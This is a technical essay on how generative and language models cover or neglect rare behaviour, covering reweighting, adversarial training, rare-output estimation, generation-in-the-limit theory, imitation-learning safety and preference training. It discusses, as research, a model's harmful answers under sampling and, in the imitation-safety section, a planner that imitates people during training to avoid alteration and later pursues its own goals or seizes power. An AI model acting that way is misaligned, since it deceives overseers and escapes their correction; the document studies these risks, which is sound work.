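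A developer can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that some of the K possibilities are more plausible than others. For example, the reports of danger that the advice line receives may resemble those in novels or on public forums. A language model trained on that text may produce a convincing D even if the 1,000 stored messages contain none, but the stored messages would provide very little evidence about whether it produced D at the right rate.

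### Reweighting the data

If the data do contain D, the simplest remedy is to make it count for more. Training then minimises a weighted log loss,

−Σ w(x) P(x) ln Q(x),

where w(x) is the weight on outcome x. Dividing by the sum of w(x)P(x) turns this into the ordinary log loss for a new target whose probabilities are proportional to w(x)P(x). The best model matches that new target. If D has a weight of 100 and everything else a weight of 1, the optimum gives D a frequency of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.999), or 9.1%.

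A simulator with these frequencies may be useful for testing software on emergencies, but it would badly mislead anyone planning staff numbers. The organisation can correct the frequencies by keeping only one in 100 of the generated D's, or by counting each D as a hundredth of a message when calculating averages.

Weighting followed by correction helps when training stops short of the optimum. With ordinary training, a forward KL of 0.01 allowed D to be about 60,000 times too rare. By the same bound, a forward KL of 0.01 from the weighted target allows D to be only about three times too rare, before or after correction. With unlimited data and a model that can match its target, the method leads back to P, just as ordinary training does. It also adds no information about how common D is. In a table of four frequencies, the corrected result is always the frequency in the dataset, so if D is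 missing from the dataset, its corrected frequency is zero.

*Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to give rare examples extra weight. The data may be biased, in which case suitable weights restore the true frequencies and the model needs no correction afterwards. Or, as with the advice line, the data may be accurate but contain infrequent cases of great importance. Rare diseases in medical records are another example.

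Their method chooses the weights automatically. It describes each training example by a list of features and gives it a *ridge leverage score*, which is higher when fewer other examples share those features. Training then draws examples in proportion to their scores. For example, a dataset might contain 900 A's, 90 B's, 9 C's and one D, with the kind of message as the only feature. With the smoothing constant from their illustrations, each message's score would be 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of messages of its kind. The examples drawn for training would then be 29% A, 29% B, 27% C and 15% D.

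In a test with eight clusters of points, four of them much rarer than the others, an ordinary GAN missed the rare clusters, but a version with leverage scores covered them. Schreurs and colleagues wanted output as even as possible across clusters, so by their measure the best simulator would send as many emergencies as routine questions. The scores also can't distinguish important cases from odd ones, so a single message of random characters would have the same score as the single D.

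### Doubling the weight of neglected cases

The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues propose adjusts the weights according to what a trained generator has neglected. Each data point starts with a weight equal to its probability under P, and each round has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the weighted data.
2. Estimate the probability g(x) that it gives to each data point x.
3. Double the weight of every point for which g(x) is less than δP(x), where δ is a fixed threshold such as ¼.

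After T rounds, the final model picks one of the T generators at random for each sample and uses it.

A discriminator provides the estimate in the second step. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the algorithm uses the discriminator's scores for the real data, so it directly detects when D is missing.

Suppose each generator matches its training data except that it ignores any outcome that makes up less than 0.5% of the data. D's share of the training data starts at 0.1% and doubles to about 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, so the fourth generator and all later ones produce it. In a mixture of 30 generators, D would make up about 0.7% of the output, seven times its true frequency. The organisation would again have to correct the frequencies afterwards, because the algorithm guarantees only a minimum frequency for each outcome.

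The argument that such a mixture exists comes from game theory. Alice chooses a generator g, Bob chooses a data point x, and Alice wins if g(x) ≥ ¼P(x). The argument assumes that for any distribution R that Bob might use to choose his point, Alice has a generator within total variation distance 0.1 of R.

If Alice knows R and picks that generator, she can lose in two ways:

- Bob's point may be one where R(x) < ¼P(x). Those points together have a probability of at most ¼ under R, because P adds up to 1.
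- Bob's point may be one where R(x) ≥ ¼P(x) but g(x) < ¼P(x). The generator gives such points a total probability of at most ¼, and R can exceed that by at most 0.1.

Alice therefore wins with a probability of at least 1 − ¼ − ¼ − 0.1 = 0.4. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if Alice can always do this well after learning Bob's random strategy, she also has a random strategy, a mixture of generators, that does as well against every point Bob could choose. For any x, generators with g(x) ≥ ¼P(x) make up at least 40% of this mixture, so it gives x a probability of at least 0.4 × ¼P(x) = 0.1P(x), which is pointwise coverage with ψ = 0.1.

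The argument depends on Alice having a generator within 0.1 of any distribution Bob chooses, even if he puts all his probability on reports of danger or on one peculiar message. Zhong and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for natural data, and it is weaker than requiring a perfect match. But it has to hold for every reweighted distribution, not just for P.

The minimax argument shows only that a good mixture exists. For the mixture that the algorithm builds, their theorem gives

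ψ = δ(1 − (γ + 2δ)/ln 2 − η),

where γ is the largest total variation distance between any generator and its training distribution. The number η accounts for the limited number of rounds, and the result applies to any set of outcomes with a probability of at least 2^(−ηT). With γ = 0.1, δ = ¼ and η = 0.01, ψ is about 1/30. By the same formula, a threshold of δ = 0.15 would give about 1/16.

For an outcome as rare as D, though, η = 0.01 requires about 1,000 generators. With 30 generators, η is 0.33 and the formula with δ = ¼ gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing about D.

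In practice the algorithm did better than that. Zhong and colleagues added 100 images of a handwritten "1" to 60,000 pictures of clothing and trained 30 generators. A classifier labelled 289 of 900,000 generated images as 1's, compared with 13 from a single GAN of similar total size and 60 from an earlier weighting method, AdaGAN. Of the images labelled as 1's, only those from Zhong and colleagues' method looked like 1's. The method still produced 1's about five times too rarely, since they made up 0.17% of the data but 0.03% of the output.

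With a finite dataset, the algorithm assigns probability 1/n to each of the n stored examples. The guarantee covers only those examples, so a program that repeated them at random would meet it perfectly, with ψ = 1. If the 1,000 messages contain no D, the algorithm has no D whose weight it can double. If they contain one, the guarantee applies to that exact message, and whether the mixture writes other reports of danger depends on how its generators generalise.

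### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, divides the data into groups and minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss. If the night makes up 1% of the data, a limit on the average forward KL over all hours allows the night's forward KL to reach 100 times that limit. A limit on the largest forward KL of any group keeps the night's forward KL within the limit, as long as the night is one of the groups.

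If each kind of message is its own group, the loss for a kind is −ln Q(x), and the largest of the four losses is lowest when the model gives every kind a frequency of 25%. Groups based on situations make more sense, but log loss is still a poor basis for comparing them. It includes the entropy of each group's behaviour, and the organisation cannot measure each group's forward KL, which excludes that entropy.

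Suppose a developer can separate messages sent after midnight from the rest, but its simulator cannot take the hour into account. Reports of danger make up 5% of messages after midnight and about 0.05% during the rest of the day. With ordinary training, the simulator's rate of such reports, Q(D), is 0.1%, which is 50 times too low after midnight. Minimising the larger of the two groups' forward KL divergences raises Q(D) to about 1.9%. This is only 2.6 times too low after midnight, but 38 times too high for the rest of the day. A simulator that could take the hour into account would avoid this trade-off because it could match both groups.

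Small groups also have little data. Of 1,000 messages, about ten would arrive after midnight, and the average number of Ds among them would be 0.5. A model flexible enough to fit those ten messages exactly would have a very low training loss on the group but could still be wrong about after-midnight messages in general.

Schreurs and colleagues mention a related approach that requires no groups. It minimises the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst-predicted share of examples. If that share is 1%, any message can receive up to 100 times its usual weight. For the four kinds of message, the optimum is then 30% each for A, B and C and 10% for D. This protects rare behaviour by making the frequencies of all behaviour more equal, so, like reweighting, it needs correction.

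### Searching for failures

Developers training a model to imitate a careful person can also search for rare requests that the person would refuse but the model accepts, then add them to the training data with the person's answers. This is the other sense of "adversarial training". It changes how often each request appears in training but not the right answer to it, so a model that can tell the requests apart needs no later correction for the changed frequencies.

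Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this approach in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid people to find examples that got past it. After the classifier was trained on those examples, people using a software tool could still find new failures, but each took 26 minutes to find instead of 13. The training did not reduce performance on ordinary examples.

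Searching longer for failures does not give the probability of failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss failures that do occur.

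### Estimating how often a model produces something rare

A developer can search for a rare output and also try to measure how often the model produces it. For a language model, Q(D) is the total probability of every text that counts as a report of danger, and there are far too many such texts to add up their probabilities. Estimating Q(D) to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion messages from the one-in-a-billion model.

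*Importance sampling* takes samples from a different model, S, that produces the rare output more often than the original model, Q, and weights each sample by Q(x)/S(x) to correct for the difference. If S wrote a D half the time and each D had a ratio of two in a billion, 100 samples would give a typical error of 10%. This reduction in samples depends on S having good coverage itself, because the estimate leaves out any type of report that Q writes but S never does.

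In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) construct S by altering a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then mix in some of the original model's probabilities so that S can produce everything the original can. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A developer who samples a simulator a few times and sees no D therefore can't conclude that the simulator can't produce one.

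*Importance sampling* can also concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it this way to estimate error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million trials to estimate an error rate of 0.1% that precisely.

Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a random input makes a very small transformer choose a particular token. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about four billion runs. Importance sampling did best overall. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to activations, the numbers computed inside the model, and extends it to events that never occurred in the sample. One version splits each activation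 into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

They still see promise in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code for its input), nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

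*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the best estimator depends on which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so that nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give an event with a probability of one in a billion. This method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were much worse, as they would be in a check for catastrophic outputs. For coverage, overestimates are worse, because an overestimate of Q(D) could convince the organisation that its simulator produces emergencies when it hardly ever does.

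The same stepwise approach works on models that outsiders can only query. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long answers, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts by mapping random numbers to tokens, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

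Jones and colleagues use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a given behaviour in a much larger set. They measure the probability p that each prompt in the small set produces the behaviour, take the ten prompts with the highest values, and fit a straight line to −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if p is 0.01% for the top prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the top prompt in 1,000, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the top prompt in 100,000.

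One study used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the large set comes from the same distribution as the small one, and a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

The most realistic prompts come from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can replay the beginnings of past conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The resulting rate is a forecast that the developer can compare with what happens after release. OpenAI reports that the method improved its estimates for several GPT-5-series models. Because the method relies on ordinary sampling, it loses precision when the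 behaviour is rare enough, as Eshra and colleagues observe.

Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of an output, and a developer could in principle use the same approach to raise Q(D). To know how far to raise it, the developer would need P(D), which none of these methods can estimate from the model.

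## Coverage and the exclusion of behaviour no human would show

Coverage stops a model from neglecting what people do, but not from doing things that no person would do. The opposite requirement, exclusion, is that

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/β for every outcome x,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. In the terms of Sajjadi and colleagues, this is perfect precision at recall β. If people never do x, Q(x) must be zero.

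A model can meet one requirement without the other. The model that sends only routine questions satisfies exclusion with β = 0.9 but lacks coverage. Writing gibberish half the time makes the other model fail exclusion for every β, although it has coverage. In practice, exclusion usually has to be looser, because a softmax gives every text nonzero probability. A developer can instead require the total probability of everything people never do to stay below a small limit.

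Data on what people do don't show what they would never do, so a model can't easily learn from them which behaviour to exclude. If the stored messages contain no reports of danger (D), a model trained only on those messages cannot distinguish D from a kind of message that nobody sends. If it gives both a probability of zero, it loses coverage of D, and if it gives both 0.1%, it produces impossible messages as often as reports of danger.

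### Why maximum likelihood spreads out

When a model is too limited to both cover human behaviour and exclude behaviour no human would show, maximum likelihood favours coverage. This is why the wide bell curve covered the empty space between the two political camps as well as the camps themselves. The same happens when a model leaves out a connection between two features. Suppose half the callers are children asking about school and half are pensioners asking about pensions, but the model generates the caller's age and the topic independently. Maximum likelihood gives each age and each topic a probability of one half, so half the simulated callers are children asking about pensions or pensioners asking about school, which nobody does. A model that produced only children asking about school would be realistic, but its forward KL would be infinite because it gives pensioners zero probability.

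Lucas and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood training never samples from the model to check the quality of its output. A discriminator adds this check, but in this example it would push the model to drop either the children or the pensioners, while the likelihood would push it to keep both. To resolve this conflict, they make the model more flexible by learning a reversible transformation of the data into a form that fits the model's simplifying assumptions.

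### Generating valid examples without knowing the rules

A more flexible model and more data do not always remove the conflict. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies it as a game without probabilities. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as everything a person might write. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a known, possibly infinite, list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a member of K that has not yet been revealed. It gets no feedback, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

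An older version of the game, due to Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, requires the algorithm to identify K, which is often impossible. In a simplified form of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, the candidates are "all whole numbers", "all whole numbers from 0 upwards", "from −1 upwards", "from −2 upwards" and so on. The adversary reveals numbers from −5 upwards until the algorithm guesses "from −5 upwards", then reveals −6 and continues until it guesses "from −6 upwards", and so on. If the algorithm makes the expected guess at every stage, K is "all whole numbers" and the algorithm has guessed wrongly infinitely often. If at some stage it never makes that guess, the adversary never goes lower, so K is the language for that stage and the algorithm never identifies it.

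Producing valid numbers is easy, because any number larger than those revealed so far belongs to every candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that valid generation is possible for every countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that their algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the chain. Eventually K is in the chain, and every candidate after it is a subset of K, so it contains only valid elements.

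These subsets can become ever thinner, which reduces breadth. In the number example, an algorithm that only counts upwards never makes a mistake, but it never produces a number below those it has seen. To do that, it would have to risk producing −6 when K starts at −5.

### When validity and breadth conflict

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask when an algorithm can have both consistency and breadth. The algorithm receives independent random draws from a distribution whose support is K. It is *consistent* if the probability that it can produce anything outside K falls to zero as the number of draws grows, and it has *breadth* if the probability that it can produce every unseen member of K rises to one.

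They prove that if the candidates are not identifiable in Gold's sense, no algorithm in a broad class can achieve both consistency and breadth. The class covers every program that writes one token at a time, including language models. The result holds because a generator with both properties could produce exactly the members of K. We can determine whether a program in this class can produce a given string, so we could identify K by comparing the generator with the candidates. When the candidates are identifiable, an algorithm can achieve both.

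If the generator eventually stops changing, allowing it to miss a finite number of strings does not help. Kalavasis and colleagues also report that later work, both their own and that of Charikar and Pabbaraju, extended the main result beyond this class of programs by using a variant of Angluin's test for identifiability.

Breadth here is the weakest form of coverage, because it concerns only what a generator *can* produce. The one-in-a-billion model would satisfy this requirement. A language model that samples from an unmodified softmax also has full breadth, since it can produce any string, but for the same reason it is never consistent. The theorem does not limit how often such a model produces invalid output.

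A result by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, does give a rate. Under certain assumptions about the data, the share of a model's output that is false is at least

(share of facts that appear exactly once in the data) − (the model's miscalibration) − 1/√n.

The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training data, as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen, and it cannot tell which of them are true. If the share is 5% in a million examples, even a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 4.9% of the time.

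The conflict disappears if the data also include negative examples, which are strings outside K labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are then possible together for every countable list. In the number example, the algorithm can use "all whole numbers" as its guess for K until the data include a number labelled invalid. Once the data include −5 as valid and −6 as invalid, only one candidate is left.

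One suggestion is that human feedback after a model's initial training can provide negative examples. For a model of people, though, a negative label has to mean "nobody would do this", whereas people who rate an assistant's answers are usually marking the ones they think are bad.

### How much breadth is left

An algorithm that must be valid can still have partial breadth. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) describe their earlier result that a valid generator can always cover half of a ranking of K's members (by how common they are, for example) in the long run. The limit is one half because the algorithm produces one string for each example the adversary reveals, so the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the algorithm produces them. With nine outputs per example, the limit would be nine tenths.

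A generator that covers half of the ranking can still have large gaps, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of K. For some lists of candidates, every valid generator leaves regions of unlimited size in which it produces almost nothing. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes this as a local form of mode collapse. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, there may be no best generator, because one that does as well as possible for one candidate may have to do worse for another. The designer then has to decide which possible populations matter most.

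Tolerating some invalid output does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of candidates for which valid generators cover a negligible share of K, and no amount of hallucination increases that share. Incomplete records also reduce the coverage that can be guaranteed. If the adversary reveals only part of K, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that the best guaranteed share is half of the share revealed.

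*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) comes closer to coverage of frequencies by requiring a generator's output to contain groups of interest in the same proportions as the training data. A generator can meet this requirement for infinite lists of candidates under certain conditions, but not if its algorithm can only check whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.

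These are all worst-case results about infinite languages. They do not show that a simulator of the advice line must have gaps, because real callers are not adversaries and we know a lot about what people are likely to write.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, put exclusion first and rely on a human to fill the gaps. Their imitator starts with a countable list of hypotheses about how the human acts, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the human act. At each step it does the following:

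1. It keeps the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the human to act instead.

Suppose the careful person from earlier receives a harmful request. One hypothesis predicts that she will certainly decline, and another that she will certainly help. The lowest probability across the two hypotheses is zero for both actions, so the imitator always asks her. Her answer eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

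If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Asking the human can add at most the same amount again, so at any one step no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the human were acting alone. The true hypothesis is always among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues limits how much small excesses can add up over many steps. For any fixed number of steps, an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the human acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts, even if the environment never resets after a mistake.

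The theorem's constants are too large for practical use. With two possible actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the theorem limits an event's probability to less than 100% only if the human would cause the event with a probability below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰, even over a single step. The doubling argument gives a much stronger limit for short tasks, since over ten steps an event can become at most 1,024 times as likely.

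The method worked much better than this in a toy example, in which the imitator chose restaurant features for a travel agency's clients. Clients would leave if the choices clearly failed to match their tastes. Across 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Most of those steps required no recommendation.

None of this guarantees coverage. Suppose the imitator generates messages for the advice line, and "asking" means using the next real message. It keeps two hypotheses: the true distribution P, and one with no D in which the other messages are slightly more common. The lower of the two probabilities for each message are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and zero, which sum to 99.9%. The imitator therefore asks 0.1% of the time, and one in a thousand of the real messages it receives is a D. Reports of danger then make up one in a million messages, which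 makes the imitator identical to the one-in-a-million model. On average, it would generate a million messages before seeing a D and rejecting the wrong hypothesis.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some events might happen only if the human were acting, because their bound on KL divergence is in the reverse direction. They also assume realisability, and choosing α requires an estimate of w.

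A less computationally demanding safeguard is to train an agent for reward and penalise it for departing from an ordinary imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that this is unreliable. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a million, an agent that always takes that action has a reverse KL of only about 14 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh. They propose using the cautious imitator as the reference instead.

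### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An AI system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
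4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

This argument requires only that the imitator exclude behaviour no human would show, so it does not require coverage. It would hold even for an imitator that reproduced only the most routine tenth of human behaviour.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Perhaps nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, in which case history does not show what people would do if they could. The second premise partly makes up for this, since someone who wanted power would still have little reason to want everyone dead.

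The fourth premise depends on what it means to imitate well. If 0.1% of a model's output is behaviour no human would show, and the rest matches human behaviour, its forward KL is only 0.001. By most measures, that is an excellent imitation. But the argument holds only if the model is good at excluding one particular kind of behaviour, and a low average error does not establish that.

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises a different objection. People plan, so a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions should learn something like their planning, but it will not learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a model could pursue power as a means to its goals. Krueger is uncertain how serious this is, and notes that the errors might be harmless or that developers might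 restrict the model to prevent such planning.

Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that a learner may prefer the rule "achieve X in the best possible way" to "achieve X as a human would" because it is simpler. They reply that the data are evidence against the simpler rule. If the best way to achieve X involves taking over the world, nobody has ever acted that way, and even very thorough human work looks nothing like it. A model might still act like a human in most situations and like an ideal planner in a few, but that is a more complicated explanation of the data than human behaviour throughout. The similarity of the two rules doesn't matter either, because training rewards the one that fits better, and an advanced learner would make the small correction.

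This reply is convincing for any planner that would have behaved differently in the recorded situations, but less convincing for one that would depart from human behaviour only when given an opportunity that no person in the data had. The human and planner hypotheses then both fit every example, as several candidate languages did in the number game, so the argument for safety depends on the learner preferring the human hypothesis. A network might also learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, which could make it dangerous for part of its training.

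Cohen and Hutter answer five other arguments, including one that a planner inside the network might imitate people during training, to avoid being altered, and pursue its own goals afterwards. They reply that such a planner would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next training update. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They do not consider this reply conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

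Their conclusion applies to pure imitators. They consider agents trained to achieve long-term goals much more dangerous. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues say that all leading language models are trained with reinforcement learning on top of imitation.

### When people are cruel

People sometimes write cruel replies, so a model with perfect coverage will too. Suppose that one in 10,000 replies people write to strangers is cruel. An assistant that matched this rate and wrote 100 million replies a day would write 10,000 cruel ones. Exclusion does not prevent this, because it rules out only behaviour no human would show.

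The cruel replies are correct for a simulator. The advice line may want to know how its software handles abusive callers, and a simulator that left those callers out would make the software look better than it is. Also, only the people running the test see the cruel replies.

An assistant's replies reach real people, so its target should be different. If c is the share of human replies that are cruel, one possible target gives cruel replies a probability of zero and divides the probability of every other reply by 1 − c. A model that matches this target perfectly fails pointwise coverage of the original P for every ψ above zero. That is no longer a fault, because the developer should measure coverage against the new target, which still includes all other human replies.

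Deciding which replies to remove is difficult. The careful person may refuse harmful requests bluntly, and a filter that classifies blunt replies as cruel would remove those refusals, even though they are the reason to imitate her.

One model may not be able to serve both purposes. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play fictional characters and found that they did worse as the characters became less moral. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, often replacing them with crude aggression. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared models before and after their training as assistants, using 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The earlier versions predicted people better in 213 comparisons, and the assistants did so in 22. In one-shot games,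 where players can't punish a past betrayal, the assistants' predictions were closer to the choices that game theory recommends.

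## How training on preferences changes coverage

Developers turn a language model into an assistant largely by training it on people's preferences. This training replaces the model's original target with a new one, so the model can lose rare behaviour even if it started with perfect coverage and the training worked as intended.

### From comparisons to a new target

Preference training usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt and picking the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x). The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores:

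probability that x beats y = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point, the base model. If Q₀ is the base model's distribution and Q is the new one, training maximises

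Σ Q(x) r(x) − β Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/Q₀(x)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the reverse KL between the new model and the base model, and β sets the strength of this penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer the reward model was trained on.

To find the best possible Q, define a distribution

Q*(x) = Q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

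where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln(Q*(x)/Q₀(x)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, Q₀ cancels and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/Q*(x)).

The first term does not depend on Q. The sum in the second term is the reverse KL between Q and Q*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Q* is therefore the only optimum, and preference training minimises reverse KL to it.

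The change of target to Q* matters more here than the direction of the divergence. A sufficiently flexible model would also reach Q* under forward KL, so if Q* covers human behaviour poorly, better optimisation will not fix that.

### Does a KL penalty avoid mode collapse?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model, the generator, to write convincing errors in mathematical solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They prove that if the base model gives every output a positive probability, the optimal generator does too, because its probability for an output x is proportional to the base model's probability Q₀(x) times an exponential, and neither can be zero. They claim that the generator therefore "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

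The proof is correct, but it establishes only the weakest form of coverage, which the one-in-a-billion model also has. Suppose the advice line's simulator starts with the right frequencies. Annotators then judge how typical its messages look, and the resulting reward is 1 for a routine question (A) and 0 for everything else. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the probability of A by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and divides all four probabilities by Z, which is about 19,800. Reports of danger (D) fall from one in a thousand to about 5 in 100 million, which is roughly 20,000 times too rare.

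Complaints and requests for a person become too rare by the same factor, so the coverage profile is 10% at every N from 2 to about 19,800. Most people would call this mode collapse, since only five messages in a million are anything other than routine questions.

The penalty is too small to prevent this. A model that sent only routine questions would have a reverse KL of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, from the base model. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.01, while the average reward would rise by 0.1.

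Juneja and colleagues do note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β approaches zero. How small β has to be depends on the scale of the rewards. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, then

Q*(x) ≥ exp(−R/β) Q₀(x) for every x,

which is pointwise coverage of the base model with ψ = exp(−R/β). For R = 1, this guarantees 37% of each original probability at β = 1, but only one part in 22,000 at β = 0.1. To guarantee half, β would have to be at least 1.44 times R. This fits a finding that *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) summarises, that the number of modes a model covers depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare in scale with the base model's probabilities.

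Juneja and colleagues also add an entropy bonus in their own training. With a bonus of weight c, the optimum is proportional to Q₀(x)^(β/(β + c)) × exp(r(x)/(β + c)). If β and c are both 0.1, D is only about 4.5 times too rare, while complaints are 42 times too rare. The bonus makes D more common only because the base model rarely produces it, and would do the same for a message that nobody sends.

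Any gap in the base model also carries over to the trained model. If the one-in-a-billion model were the base, the same training would reduce D to about 5 in 100 trillion.

Some researchers think a remedy should target the aim of maximising average reward, not the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to that aim, which the penalty only counteracts. Without a penalty, a model that always gives one top-scoring answer earns as much reward as one that varies among several such answers.

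Training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even after accuracy on the training problems can no longer improve. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained small transformers to find paths through a network. Without a KL penalty, the variety of the paths kept falling after the model had reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. A penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

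### A 60/40 split

Suppose the organisation now trains an assistant to reply to callers, and 60% of people prefer a formal reply while 40% prefer a friendly one. Under Bradley–Terry, the formal reply's score must be higher by ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the base model writes each kind half the time, the optimum has

formal : friendly = (60/40)^(1/β) : 1.

At β = 1, the model reproduces the original 60/40 split. At β = 0.5 the split becomes 69/31, and at β = 0.1 it becomes 98.3/1.7, so the model gives the friendly reply about 23 times less often than people prefer it. If the original split is 80/20 instead, the minority's reply appears about once in a million times at β = 0.1.

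Even β = 1 preserves the split only because the base model wrote formal replies half the time. If it had written them 90% of the time, the result would have been 93/7. Developers can also lose the minority's choices before this stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise.

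### Why one reward cannot represent two groups

With more than two replies, there may be no value of β that recovers what people want. Suppose the assistant can also write a neutral reply, and 45% of annotators rank the replies formal, neutral, friendly. Another 45% rank them in the opposite order. The last 10% put neutral first and are evenly divided about the other two.

Neutral is the first choice of only 10% of people, while each of the other two options is the first choice of 45%. But Neutral beats each of them in 55% of comparisons, so it gets the highest score, by about 0.2. If the base model gives all three options equal probability and β = 0.1, Neutral makes up 79% of the trained model's replies. Raising β lowers that share towards a third but never below it, so no value of β makes the replies match people's first choices.
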